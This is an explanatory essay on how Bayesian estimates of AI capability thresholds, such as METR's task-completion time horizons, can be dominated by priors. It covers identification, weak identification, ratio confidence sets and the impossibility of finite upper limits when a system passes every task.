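# Prior-dominated estimates of AI capability thresholds

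## How an estimate can repeat its own assumption

A Bayesian estimate combines data with a prior, which is what the analyst assumed before seeing the data. The estimate is prior-dominated when the prior determines most of the result. This often happens with estimates of AI capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which some stated outcome begins, because the levels people most want to know about tend to be at or beyond the limit of what anyone has tested.

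In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a growth curve to test results from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. On this curve, AI ability becomes infinite at a finite date. Moss wrote that the estimate of that date "didn't really move from the prior at all".

The computation had worked correctly. Moss was not surprised, and took the result as a sign that the data are uninformative about the date. But software that fits such a model still returns a date and a range, and a reader who saw only those could not tell whether they came from the data or from the model's starting assumption.

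### Prior, likelihood, posterior

A parameter is a number in a statistical model whose value the analyst does not know: an AI system's success rate on some task, say, or the year in which a curve crosses a line. Before using the data, a Bayesian analyst spreads probability over the possible values, and this distribution is the prior. It may come from personal belief, expert judgment or past results, or the analyst may make it vague on purpose, as Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, explain. The likelihood is the probability of the data that actually turned up, worked out for each possible value of the parameter. Multiply prior by likelihood at every value, rescale so that the total is one, and the result is the posterior, the distribution the analyst should hold after seeing the data. With θ for the parameter and y for the data, Bayes' theorem reads

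p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) · p(θ) / p(y)

where p(θ) is the prior, p(y | θ) the likelihood and p(θ | y) the posterior. The overall probability of the data, p(y), does the rescaling.

Suppose an AI system attempts a task eight times and succeeds six times. The probability of exactly six successes is 0.30 if its true success rate is 0.7, and 0.01 if the rate is 0.3. An analyst who initially thought those two rates were equally likely would end up about 97% sure that the rate is 0.7.

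Now suppose the two candidates are 0.7 and 0.75. The probability of the data is 0.30 under the first and 0.31 under the second, so the analyst who started at 50–50 ends at 49–51, and a colleague who started at 90–10 in favor of 0.7 ends within a percentage point of where they began. The same eight attempts that nearly settle the earlier question barely help with this one, so whether an estimate has enough data behind it depends on the question being asked.

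Analysts usually summarize a posterior by its mean or median and a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, most often 95%. Moss's credible interval for the doubling time of METR's main measure is 3.7 to 5.1 months, assuming steady exponential growth. Given that model and the prior, there is a 95% chance that the doubling time lies in that range. So the data held a good deal of information about the recent pace of growth, although they held none about a date of infinite growth. The 95% figure also depends on the model, and Moss considers the credible intervals too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times behind the data as exactly known.

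METR's own published ranges are confidence intervals, which are calculated without a prior, although they do depend on other assumptions. METR (2026) describes redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random, refitting the curve each time and recording how much the answer varies.

### The same format with and without evidence

The cleanest case uses normal distributions, and Sosa and colleagues work it through in slightly different notation. Let the prior be a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation 1. Let the data supply an average y with standard error s, the typical size of the error in that average. The posterior is again a bell curve, and its mean is

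w·y + (1 − w)·m, with w = 1/(1 + s²).

Its standard deviation is √(1 − w). The weight w is the share of the answer that comes from the data. Take m = 2 and y = 5, so that the assumption and the observations disagree, and vary only the quality of the data:

| Standard error s | Weight on the data, w | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.95 | 0.4 to 4.2 |
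| 1 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 2.1 to 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 4.8 | 0.29 | 4.2 to 5.3 |

With s = 3, the analyst publishes an estimate of 2.3, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.2. The prior alone would have given 2.0, with an interval from 0.0 to 4.0, so the observations, which averaged 5, raised the estimate by only 0.3. With s = 0.3, which takes a hundred times as many observations of the same quality, the analyst publishes 4.8, and that estimate depends mostly on the observations. The two results look alike on the page because each is a point estimate with an interval.

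The two estimates differ in how much they move when the prior changes. Raising m from 2 to 3 raises the estimate with s = 3 by 0.90 and the estimate with s = 0.3 by 0.08. As a working definition, an estimate is prior-dominated if changing the prior moves the estimate by about as much.

A prior-dominated estimate can have a narrow interval, unlike the one in the top row. For a prior with standard deviation τ, the weight on the data is w = τ²/(τ² + s²). If an analyst with a very confident prior (τ = 0.1) uses the good data (s = 0.3), w falls back to 0.10. The estimate is 2.3 again, but the 95% interval now runs from 2.1 to 2.5, narrower than any in the table. A careful analyst would notice that an average of 5 with a standard error of 0.3 conflicts sharply with such a prior, but the interval alone doesn't show this conflict.

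If there are good grounds for m, it is right to rely on it when the data are poor, and being able to do so is much of the reason for using the method. It becomes a problem when a reader mistakes the result for a measurement.

### Task length as a threshold

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the best-known capability threshold in AI, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of frontier systems such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

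To estimate a horizon, METR has AI systems attempt tasks for which it has a human completion time, either timed or estimated, and fits a curve to each system's successes and failures. The probability of success on a task of length t is

σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the success rate is σ(0), or one half. A system with h at one hour and β at 0.87 would succeed on about 77% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 23% of attempts at four-hour tasks. h and β also determine the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon, for example, is h·(1/4)^(1/β), or about 12 minutes for this system.

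METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon of two hours does not mean that a system can work unattended for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time.

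The curve has two unknowns, the slope and h, and a single number cannot determine both. METR met this problem when it extended the method to other organizations' benchmarks, many of which publish only an overall percentage. For those benchmarks, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) sets the slope to the average from METR's original task suite, roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length (0.87 in the formula above), and estimates only h. The method is not Bayesian and the post reports no prior, but a fixed slope acts as a prior of zero width, so the data cannot change it.

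A milder form of this problem can occur even with full results on every task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR brackets a system's ability between easy tasks it can solve and harder ones it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made the upper bound hard to place. METR wrote that the fit for this system was "less constrained by data and more strongly influenced by modelling assumptions".

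These figures and the statistical re-analyses of them are based on a suite of about 230 tasks that METR has since extended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite.

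### Letting tasks differ in difficulty

METR's curve predicts a system's chance of success from task length alone, so two tasks of the same length get the same prediction. GPT-5's results suggest that other differences between tasks also matter. Item response theory, a family of models long used in educational testing, estimates each task's difficulty along with each system's ability.

Moss explains the model with an exam of 50 questions taken by 200 students. Raw percentages are a poor guide to mathematical ability because they depend on which questions were on the exam. The model instead gives each student an ability score and each question a difficulty. In the version closest to METR's curve, each question also has a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. The model estimates all these numbers together from the table of right and wrong answers.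 For AI, the systems are the students and the tasks are the questions.

The resulting scale has no natural units. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. METR's data are unusual because each task comes with a human completion time, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, regard this anchoring of ability to an outside scale as the key idea of the time-horizon plot. In Moss's model, a task's difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of its human time, plus a random adjustment for each task. Nguyen and Fithian allow the relation to curve. Their fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

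A more realistic model has more parameters, and each of them needs data. One could go further than Moss did and also treat each task's true human time as unknown. But METR's public files give one combined time per task, and Moss, replying to comments on the analysis, expected a model built on them to be "very prior-driven".

### Forecast events and danger levels

Much of the interest in time horizons comes from what people expect to happen when the horizons get long enough. Forecasting these events needs a second type of threshold, the capability level at which each event occurs. Moss calculates when the 50% horizon will reach 125 years, and assumes for the sake of argument that this level corresponds to an automated coder in the AI Futures forecasting group's scenarios. Other forecasters use other milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the arrival of systems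 that could fully automate AI research or do all digital tasks.

A date for such an event combines an estimate of when the horizon will reach 125 years with an estimate of whether 125 years is the right level. METR's data have some bearing on the first, through an assumed growth curve. But forecasters cannot infer the horizon at which coding becomes automated from success rates on software tasks of a few hours, and they have no past cases of the event to calibrate against. They have to assume the level, which makes it a prior whether or not they write it down as a distribution.

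The remaining type of threshold is a danger level in a safety framework, the document in which an AI developer says which capabilities would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. After METR investigated how much Anthropic's systems were speeding up its research, METR's Ajeya Cotra said that, on her reading of the report and the policy, the company seemed to have already crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

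The evidence in a case like this is a mixture of indirect signs, with no success curve to fit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations". If a piece of evidence is about equally probable under each interpretation, the likelihood is nearly flat across them, so two careful people with different priors can read the same unredacted file and still disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold.

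## Identified, partly identified and weakly identified parameters

When the likelihood is flat, more evidence of the same kind helps only in some cases, which statisticians distinguish using the concept of identification. A parameter is identified if different values imply different probability distributions for the data. Two values that imply the same distribution are observationally equivalent, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

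A parameter is identified if an analyst with unlimited data, who therefore knew the distribution of the data exactly, could work out its value. San Martín (2018), in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who used this thought experiment in 1949 to separate the problems of finite samples from those that would remain in an infinite one. Identification in this sense depends on the model and the kind of data, while precision also depends on the amount of data.

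### When the data show only a sum

Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, give an example in which each observation comes from a bell curve with mean a + b and standard deviation 1. In AI testing, a could be a system's skill at some kind of problem and b the boost from having met the test questions in training, with scores that reflect only the total. Scores that average 2 fit a = 1 and b = 1 exactly as well as a = 5 and b = −3. The likelihood therefore has a ridge, a line of pairs that fit equally well, so the sum is identified but a is not.

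A Bayesian analyst can compute a posterior for a parameter even when the data do not identify it. Suppose the data depend on *a* and *b* only through their sum, and there are enough observations to establish that the sum is 2. If *a* and *b* have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior for *a* is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71, and its 95% credible interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4. This posterior has a different mean from the prior and is narrower, although the data cannot distinguish *a* = 1 from *a* = 5.

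A definition that the statistician Philip Dawid gave in 1979 shows how this happens. As Sosa and colleagues present it, one splits the parameters into θ₁ and θ₂, and θ₂ is non-identified if

p(θ₂ | θ₁, y) = p(θ₂ | θ₁).

Here θ₁ is the sum and θ₂ is a. For someone who already knows the sum, the data add nothing about a. The condition holds exactly when the likelihood does not depend on θ₂ once θ₁ is given, because Bayes' theorem then multiplies every value of θ₂ by the same factor. But analysts usually report the posterior for θ₂ alone, which averages over the remaining uncertainty about θ₁:

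p(θ₂ | y) = ∫ p(θ₂ | θ₁) p(θ₁ | y) dθ₁.

The data affect the posterior only through p(θ₁ | y), and p(θ₂ | θ₁) comes entirely from the prior. If the prior links a to the sum a + b, learning about the sum also shifts the posterior for a. Even independent priors on a and b create such a link, since a large sum makes a large a more probable.

Correlation between a and b can make the effect much stronger. If their prior correlation is ρ, exact knowledge of the sum leaves a with variance (1 − ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.9 the standard deviation is 0.22 and the interval for a runs from 0.6 to 1.4. The variance has fallen by 95% from its prior value of 1, so a looks well measured. Raising the prior mean of a by 1 and lowering that of b by 1 leaves the prior for the sum unchanged, but the interval for a becomes 1.6 to 2.4. The two intervals don't overlap, even though the data fit both priors equally well.

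So a posterior that differs from its prior does not prove that the parameter is identified. How far it moves depends on how the analyst's prior relates the parameters to each other. If the prior standard deviations are 1 for a and 2 for b, and their correlation is −0.5, then a is uncorrelated with a + b, and its posterior is identical to its prior.

### Whether a proper prior solves the problem

*How likelihood and identification went Bayesian*, a history of the two concepts, describes a long debate among Bayesians, who at first disagreed on whether identification concerned the prior, the likelihood or the posterior. San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, quote two of the best-known positions. Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Joseph Kadane called identification "a property of the likelihood function",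 the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. These views are compatible because a proper prior, one whose total probability is one, gives a proper posterior and so makes inference possible without identifying the parameter.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that a proper prior on all the parameters always permits an analysis, but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because the data are uninformative about some quantity, whose posterior is the same as its prior. In the example with equal prior variances, that quantity is a − b, whatever the correlation.

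Poirier also warns about improper priors, such as one that spreads probability evenly over the whole number line. Analysts often choose these to influence the result as little as possible. If both a and b have such a prior, nothing limits how far along the ridge the true pair might lie, so a has no proper posterior. A very wide proper prior avoids this problem, but the width of the posterior then mostly reflects the width the analyst chose for the prior.

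Wechsler, Izbicki and Esteves (2013) use the search for a plane that crashed in one of several regions to argue that even a non-identified model can provide information about the parameter of interest. Suppose there are three equally probable regions, and a search of region 1 would find the plane 80% of the time if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the probability of region 1 falls from 33% to 9%, and the probabilities of regions 2 and 3 rise to 45% each. San Martín uses the same example to reply that the search provides information only about whether the plane is in region 1. The odds between regions 2 and 3 stay the same however often the searchers return to region 1.

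The 45% is a correct probability, and a coordinator deciding whether to leave region 1 can use it, but the search provides no information for choosing between regions 2 and 3. San Martín and González say that without identification a Bayesian analysis of substantively meaningful parameters offers only "illusory solutions". That seems too strong when the prior is well supported on other grounds, but they rightly advise anyone who reports such a posterior to warn users that the data updated only the identified part.

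Researchers sometimes overlook the problem. Jiang and Ding (2020), in *Identification of Causal Effects Within Principal Strata Using Auxiliary Variables*, studied models that others had already used to estimate treatment effects in subgroups that nobody can observe directly, and found that only some of the models were identified.

A prior can create identification only by ruling values out completely. If the analyst insists that a equals b, then a is half of a + b. Florens and Simoni regard this kind of identification as artificial. METR's fixed slope works the same way, by excluding every other slope.

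### Choosing a zero and a unit

Some non-identified quantities do no harm because nobody needs to know them. The zero point and unit of an ability scale are of this kind. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates how fast AI prices have fallen for a given level of quality, and measures quality with a model from the item response family, fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The score s of a system with ability θ, expressed as a proportion, follows

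ln(s / (1 − s)) = a(θ − d) + error,

where d is now the difficulty of the benchmark and a its discrimination. As in Moss's model, shifting every θ and d by the same amount changes no predicted score. Neither does doubling every θ and d while halving every a. More benchmark results would not help, so Zhu fixes the scale by decree and gives GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. A system with ability 0 should then score about 50% on GPQA Diamond, and one with ability 1 about 73%.

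Choosing a different reference benchmark would change all the numbers without changing the predictions, much like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its zero and unit must also be set by convention, so a value on it is meaningful only relative to other values. Time horizons don't have this problem because their unit comes from human completion times.

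A convention fixes the scale's zero and unit but not the spacing of systems along it. Zhu links older and newer benchmarks through ten anchor benchmarks, six of which showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six left the ranking of systems almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but reduced the estimated yearly fall in log price by 0.40 under one treatment of measurement error and by 0.51 under another. Under a third, the reduction was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. The first two reductions are large, since all of Zhu's estimates of the fall lie between 0.34 and 0.89.

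That result matters for capability thresholds because estimating how far today's systems are from some level of ability depends on the spacing. Agreement about how systems rank gives little assurance about that distance.

### When the data set limits

Partly identified parameters fall between identified and non-identified ones. A parameter is partly identified if unlimited data would rule out some of its possible values but leave a range, called the identified set, whose values the data cannot tell apart.

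Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, uses a real HIV survey as an example. The survey took blood from 787 people, of whom 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had missing results. If all the missing results were negative, the share of the sample with HIV would be 52/787, or 6.6%. If all were positive, it would be 88/787, or 11.2%. Sampling error makes these limits somewhat uncertain for the wider population. A larger survey with the same proportions would reduce that uncertainty, but the limits would still be 6.6% and 11.2%.

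Where prevalence falls within the limits depends on the share of missing results that are positive, and the survey contains no information about this share. If this share is the same as among the known results, prevalence is 6.9%, and if it is one half, 8.9%. Gustafson first analyzes the survey with a uniform prior over the four combinations of positive or negative and observed or missing. The posterior for the unknown share is then uniform between 0 and 1 for any dataset, and the posterior mean for prevalence is 9.1%. He then assumes that results are missing at random, meaning that positive and negative results are equally likely to be missing. Under this assumption, prevalence is fully identified, with a posterior mean of 7.0%. The two posterior means differ by about two percentage points because of an assumption that cannot be checked with the survey data.

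The data cannot test the assumption that results are missing at random, although a Bayesian calculation can appear to do so. Gustafson gives the two analyses equal weight beforehand, and after updating on the data, the analysis that assumes missingness at random has 79% of the weight. Gustafson points out that such comparisons are often sensitive to the priors inside each model. Here the whole increase comes from the priors on the proportion of results that would be missing. The missing-at-random analysis gives more prior probability to a proportion as low as the 4.6% that occurred. The revised weights therefore reflect how many results were missing and contain no information about which ones.

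### When the data help too little

A weakly identified parameter is identified in principle, so its likelihood has a peak. But the likelihood is so flat across the values of interest that the available data barely distinguish between them.

Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, illustrates this with a regression that has two observations and two predictors. Let r be the correlation between the predictors. From the data alone, the standard error of the first coefficient is 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1 when r = 0, 2.3 when r = 0.9 and 7.1 when r = 0.99. At r = 1 the predictors are identical and only the sum of the coefficients affects the data, as in the a + b example. When r is just below 1, unlimited data would still determine both coefficients, but at r = 0.99 an analyst needs about fifty times as many observations as at r = 0 for the same precision.

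There is no agreed cutoff for weak identification. On the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022) doubts that a strict definition would be useful, since with proper priors and finite data "everything's a little bit identified" and nothing is completely identified. Another post there, *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?*, favors defining identification by the model and the data together, whereas the tradition in economics is to define it independently of any particular sample.

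This disagreement makes little difference to someone using an estimate today, because the prior determines the estimate in either case. It matters more for planning the next round of testing, because more data of the same kind will eventually yield a precise estimate of a weakly identified parameter, while a non-identified one requires a different kind of data or a new assumption.

Cademartori does propose a measurable definition. It uses entropy, written h, which is larger the more spread out a distribution is. A parameter is weakly identified for the data y, at a tolerance ε that the analyst chooses, if

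h(θ | y) > h(θ) − ε,

that is, if the data reduce the entropy by less than ε. For bell curves the reduction is the logarithm of the prior standard deviation divided by the posterior one, so halving the standard deviation reduces the entropy by 0.69.

This definition is relative to the prior, as Cademartori stresses. Adding prior information can make a parameter more weakly identified while its posterior gets narrower. The definition can also disagree with Dawid's, because entropy depends on the prior and the data together. In the a + b example with ρ = 0.9, the entropy of a falls by 1.5, so a does not count as weakly identified at a tolerance of 0.69, even though the likelihood cannot separate its values at all.

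### Three problems that look similar

A small sample makes the estimate of every parameter in a model less precise, whereas weak identification can leave one parameter poorly determined even when the same sample determines others well. Moss estimated both the doubling time and the date of infinite growth from the same test results, so the number of results cannot by itself explain why the data informed only the estimate of the doubling time.

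A wrong model can produce a likelihood that peaks sharply at the wrong value. Suppose every missing result in the HIV survey was positive, so the true prevalence was 11.2%. An analyst who assumed that results were missing at random and kept enlarging the survey would get ever narrower intervals around 6.9%. The model would also fit the observed results perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

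An estimate can be prior-dominated even when the parameter is well identified, if a very confident prior conflicts with good data. In the earlier example of this, the observed average was more than nine standard deviations from its expected value, given the prior and the measurement error. An analyst who sees such a conflict should question the prior or the model before collecting more data. When a parameter is weakly identified, the analyst gets no such warning, because the data are about equally probable under almost any value that the prior favors.

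### What a richer model costs

When a model looks wrong, analysts usually add parameters to it. Cademartori studies how this affects identification. A model is an expansion of a simpler one if fixing its extra parameters at some value recovers the simpler model, as when setting an added predictor's coefficient to zero removes that predictor.

Cademartori studies how the expansion changes two quantities. The first is how much an analyst can expect to learn from the data about the parameters that both models share. The second is the uncertainty about the distribution of new data that remains after fitting, which makes a bad fit harder to detect. The main theorem bounds both quantities, and as the number of parameters grows, the bounds shift toward less learning and more remaining uncertainty. An expansion that avoids one of these problems is at greater risk of the other.

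Adding a second predictor to a regression makes the first coefficient weakly identified if the two predictors are nearly identical. If they are uncorrelated, the estimate of the first coefficient stays as precise as it was, but predictions of new observations become more uncertain.

The theorem's limits may be loose, and Cademartori does not expect them to describe every model and dataset. A prior that makes the parameters strongly dependent on one another can also avoid the exchange, as some priors for regressions with many predictors do. But this is the same mechanism that narrowed the interval for a at ρ = 0.9, so the extra precision is only as good as the grounds for believing that the parameters are related in that way.

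## Why a threshold above the hardest task is left to the prior

A system that passes every task in a test probably has a time horizon at least close to the length of those tasks. It is much harder to tell how far above that length the horizon lies, so an analyst who reports a figure takes the upper part of the estimate from the prior.

### Five tasks, all passed

Suppose a system attempts five tasks that each take a skilled person 16 hours, and passes all five. Assume that METR's curve is right and that the slope β is 1. A system with a time horizon of h hours then passes one such task with probability h/(h + 16). If the attempts are independent, the likelihood of h is

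(h / (h + 16))⁵.

The table combines this likelihood with two priors on five candidate horizons. The equal prior gives each candidate 20%. The halving prior gives each candidate half the probability of the next shorter one.

| Horizon | Likelihood | Posterior, equal prior | Halving prior | Posterior, halving prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.0003 | 0.02% | 52% | 0.1% |
| 16 hours | 0.031 | 1.5% | 26% | 6.3% |
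| 64 hours | 0.328 | 16% | 13% | 33% |
| 256 hours | 0.739 | 37% | 6% | 37% |
| 1,024 hours | 0.925 | 46% | 3% | 23% |

After five passes, both analysts nearly rule out a horizon of 16 hours or less. The analyst with the equal prior gives it a probability of 1.6%, and the analyst with the halving prior gives it 6.4%, down from 77%.

The five passes provide much weaker evidence for choosing between longer horizons. The likelihood of 256 hours is 24 times that of 16 hours, but the likelihood of 1,024 hours is only 1.25 times that of 256 hours. An analyst who thought 1,024 and 256 hours equally probable before the test now favors 1,024 by 1.25 to 1. One who thought 1,024 half as probable as 256 still favors 256, by 1.6 to 1. Because a likelihood cannot exceed 1, even an infinite horizon fits the five passes only 1.35 times as well as 256 hours does.

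The answer therefore depends heavily on where the analyst ends the list of candidates. Adding 4,096 hours to the equal prior cuts the probability of 1,024 hours from 46% to 31%, and 4,096 hours becomes the most probable value, at 33%. A continuous prior has the same problem. If it is spread evenly over the logarithm of h between 1 and 1,000 hours, the posterior median is 289 hours and the 95% credible interval runs from 30 to 944 hours. If it extends to 10,000 hours instead, the same five results give a median of about 1,060 hours and an interval from 43 to about 9,000. With no upper limit, there is no proper posterior, because the likelihood stays close to 1 however large h becomes.

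In this version of the example, the horizon is weakly identified, so more tasks of the same length would eventually help, though longer tasks would be more efficient. Each further pass multiplies the odds of a 1,024-hour horizon against a 256-hour one by 1.046, so 67 passes in a row would raise even odds to about 20 to 1. But this calculation assumes that the slope is 1.

### When the slope is unknown as well

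The five passes would multiply the odds of a 1,024-hour horizon against a 256-hour one by 1.02 if the slope were 2, and by 1.69 if it were 0.5. So the little information the passes give about long horizons depends on the slope, which an analyst learns by seeing how success falls off as tasks get longer. A suite that ends before the system starts to fail doesn't show that decline. METR, whose suite had no task longer than 30 hours, describes the right-hand tail of its fitted curve as "not meaningfully constrained".

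If the slope can take any positive value, the likelihood no longer distinguishes between horizons above 16 hours. A horizon of 17 hours with a slope of 100 gives the system a 99.8% chance of passing each task and a 99% chance of passing all five. A horizon of 10,000 hours with a slope of 1 fits about as well. With a suitable slope, any horizon above 16 hours can bring the chance of passing all five arbitrarily close to 100%. A horizon below 16 hours can't raise it above 3.1%, the chance of getting five heads in five coin flips. The data therefore still give a lower limit, but more 16-hour tasks would never distinguish 17 hours from 10,000.

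A Bayesian analyst usually deals with the slope by averaging the likelihood over a prior for it, which gives what statisticians call an integrated likelihood. *Integrated likelihood methods for eliminating nuisance parameters* (Berger, Liseo and Wolpert, 1999) argues that this step deserves study in its own right, though people often treat it as an incidental by-product of Bayesian analysis. Here, the prior on the slope determines how strongly the averaged likelihood favors longer horizons. If slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2 are equally probable, it again favors 1,024 over 256 hours, by a factor of 1.21. If all the weight is on very steep slopes, the factor is almost exactly 1.

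Real suites contain tasks of many lengths, and most systems fail some of them, so the slope is usually estimable with some error. How that error affects the horizon is easier to see if one writes the curve as a straight line in the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success:

log-odds of success = a − β ln t, with a = β ln h.

The intercept a is the log-odds on a task whose length is one unit of time. Rearranging gives ln h = a/β, so the logarithm of the time horizon is the ratio of two estimated quantities. If the slope β could be close to zero, the ratio could be almost anything.

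### Confidence sets for a ratio

The standard way to put confidence limits on a ratio is Edgar Fieller's method. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007) note in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* that practitioners often avoid it because the results do not look like ordinary confidence intervals.

The method tests every possible value of the ratio. If r is the true value of a/β, then a − rβ is zero. The analyst therefore computes a − rβ from the estimates â and β̂, and keeps r if the answer is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of zero:

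(â − rβ̂)² ≤ 1.96² · (v_a − 2rc + r²v_β).

Here v_a and v_β are the squared standard errors of the two estimates and c is their covariance. With small samples and estimated variances, a slightly larger number replaces 1.96. The values of r that pass form the 95% confidence set. If the estimates are normally distributed, this set contains the true ratio exactly 95% of the time in repeated samples.

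Because the condition is quadratic in r, the set can take three shapes. It may be an ordinary interval, everything outside an interval, or the entire number line. Measure task length in units of 16 hours, so that a is the log-odds on a 16-hour task and r is ln(h/16). Let â be 1, a success rate of 73%, with a standard error of 0.3. Let β̂ be 0.8, and let the two errors be uncorrelated. The best estimate of the horizon is 56 hours. What happens to its limits depends on how precisely the analyst knows the slope:

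| Standard error of the slope | Fieller's 95% set | Estimate ± 1.96 approximate standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26 to 266 hours | 21 to 145 hours |
| 0.5 | above 23 hours, or below 4.5 minutes | 10 to 305 hours |

With the larger standard error, Fieller's set has no upper limit. It also includes horizons below 4.5 minutes, because the slope might be negative, meaning that success rises as tasks get longer. An analyst who rules out a negative slope is left with every horizon above 23 hours. If â had been 0.3 instead of 1, the set would have included every horizon.

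*Ratios* (2007) states that the interval for a ratio is finite only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. Here the denominator is the slope, and a slope of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.5 fails this condition because its 95% interval, −0.2 to 1.8, includes zero. The usual shortcut, shown in the right-hand column, calculates a standard error for the ratio itself and gives a finite interval whether or not the slope meets the condition.

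### Why no method can always give a finite interval

Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables* that, for some models, no method can keep its coverage and always produce an upper limit. No interval in these models can combine a positive guaranteed coverage with a finite expected length. The result applies to inverse regression, in which an analyst fits a line and then works out which input would produce a given output. Finding the task length at which success reaches 50% is a problem of the same kind. The result also applies to most regressions whose predictor is measured with error, as human completion times are.

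Moss (2019), in *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model*, restates the theorem with three conditions that one can check against the five tasks, even with the slope fixed at 1:

1. Some sequence of distributions in the model converges to a limit. As h grows, the distribution of results converges to one in which the system always passes all five.
2. Every distribution in the model gives positive probability to whatever can happen under that limit. A system with any horizon above zero has some chance of five passes.
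3. The parameter grows without limit along the sequence. The sequence here consists of ever larger values of h.

When all three conditions hold, any confidence set with a positive coverage guarantee must have some positive probability of being infinitely wide, whatever the parameter's true value.

When a system passes all five tasks, no finite upper limit on its horizon can give 95% coverage for every possible horizon. If a method reports an upper limit of 1,000 hours whenever a system passes all five, a system with a horizon of 100,000 hours will get an interval that excludes its true horizon 99.9% of the time. Raising the limit to a million hours creates the same problem for systems with still longer horizons. The valid one-sided 95% confidence interval runs from 19.5 hours to infinity, because a system with a horizon of 19.5 hours has a 5% chance of passing all five.

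Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, gives a broader result that also applies to pass/fail data. Its main premise is that the model has a point near which the quantity of interest can take any value in some large set while the distribution of the data hardly changes. With a free slope, that point is a = 0 and β = 0, where the system has a 50% chance of passing each task regardless of length. The parameters can approach this point with the ratio a/β fixed at any value, and the data will look more and more like coin flips. Dufour also assumes that the distribution of the data changes continuously as the parameters approach this point, along with some technical conditions.

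At the troublesome point, a valid 95% confidence set must include each possible value of the ratio at least 95% of the time, because the data are equally likely under all of them. The set must also be unbounded at least 95% of the time. Near that point, unbounded sets are almost as frequent. Because every parameter value here allows the same outcomes, an unbounded set has a nonzero probability at every parameter value. Excluding the point by assumption doesn't change these conclusions, since values arbitrarily close to it remain.

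A method whose intervals are always finite therefore has a true coverage of zero, whatever its nominal coverage. Dufour applies this to the shortcut of adding and subtracting standard errors, and also to the bootstrap, the resampling technique behind METR's published ranges, whenever it yields only finite intervals. Coverage here means the worst case over all possible true values, so the interval would almost always miss for some systems but may do well for many others. For example, the shortcut may be quite accurate for a system that passes nearly every short task and fails most long ones, because such a system is far from β = 0. The more realistic danger for AI evaluations is that a system passes every task, since a strong enough system will do so on any fixed set.

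Each way to weaken the conclusion requires an assumption about the quantity that the data leave open. An analyst can assume that horizons above some maximum are impossible. Dufour shows that at the troublesome point a valid 95% set must then span the whole permitted range at least 90% of the time, so its upper limit would be the maximum the analyst chose. An analyst can instead assume that the denominator stays above some positive value. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows that, for ratios of averages, finite valid intervals are then possible up to a certain confidence level. This would help with an imprecise slope but not with the five passes, which leave the horizon without an upper limit even when the slope is exactly 1.

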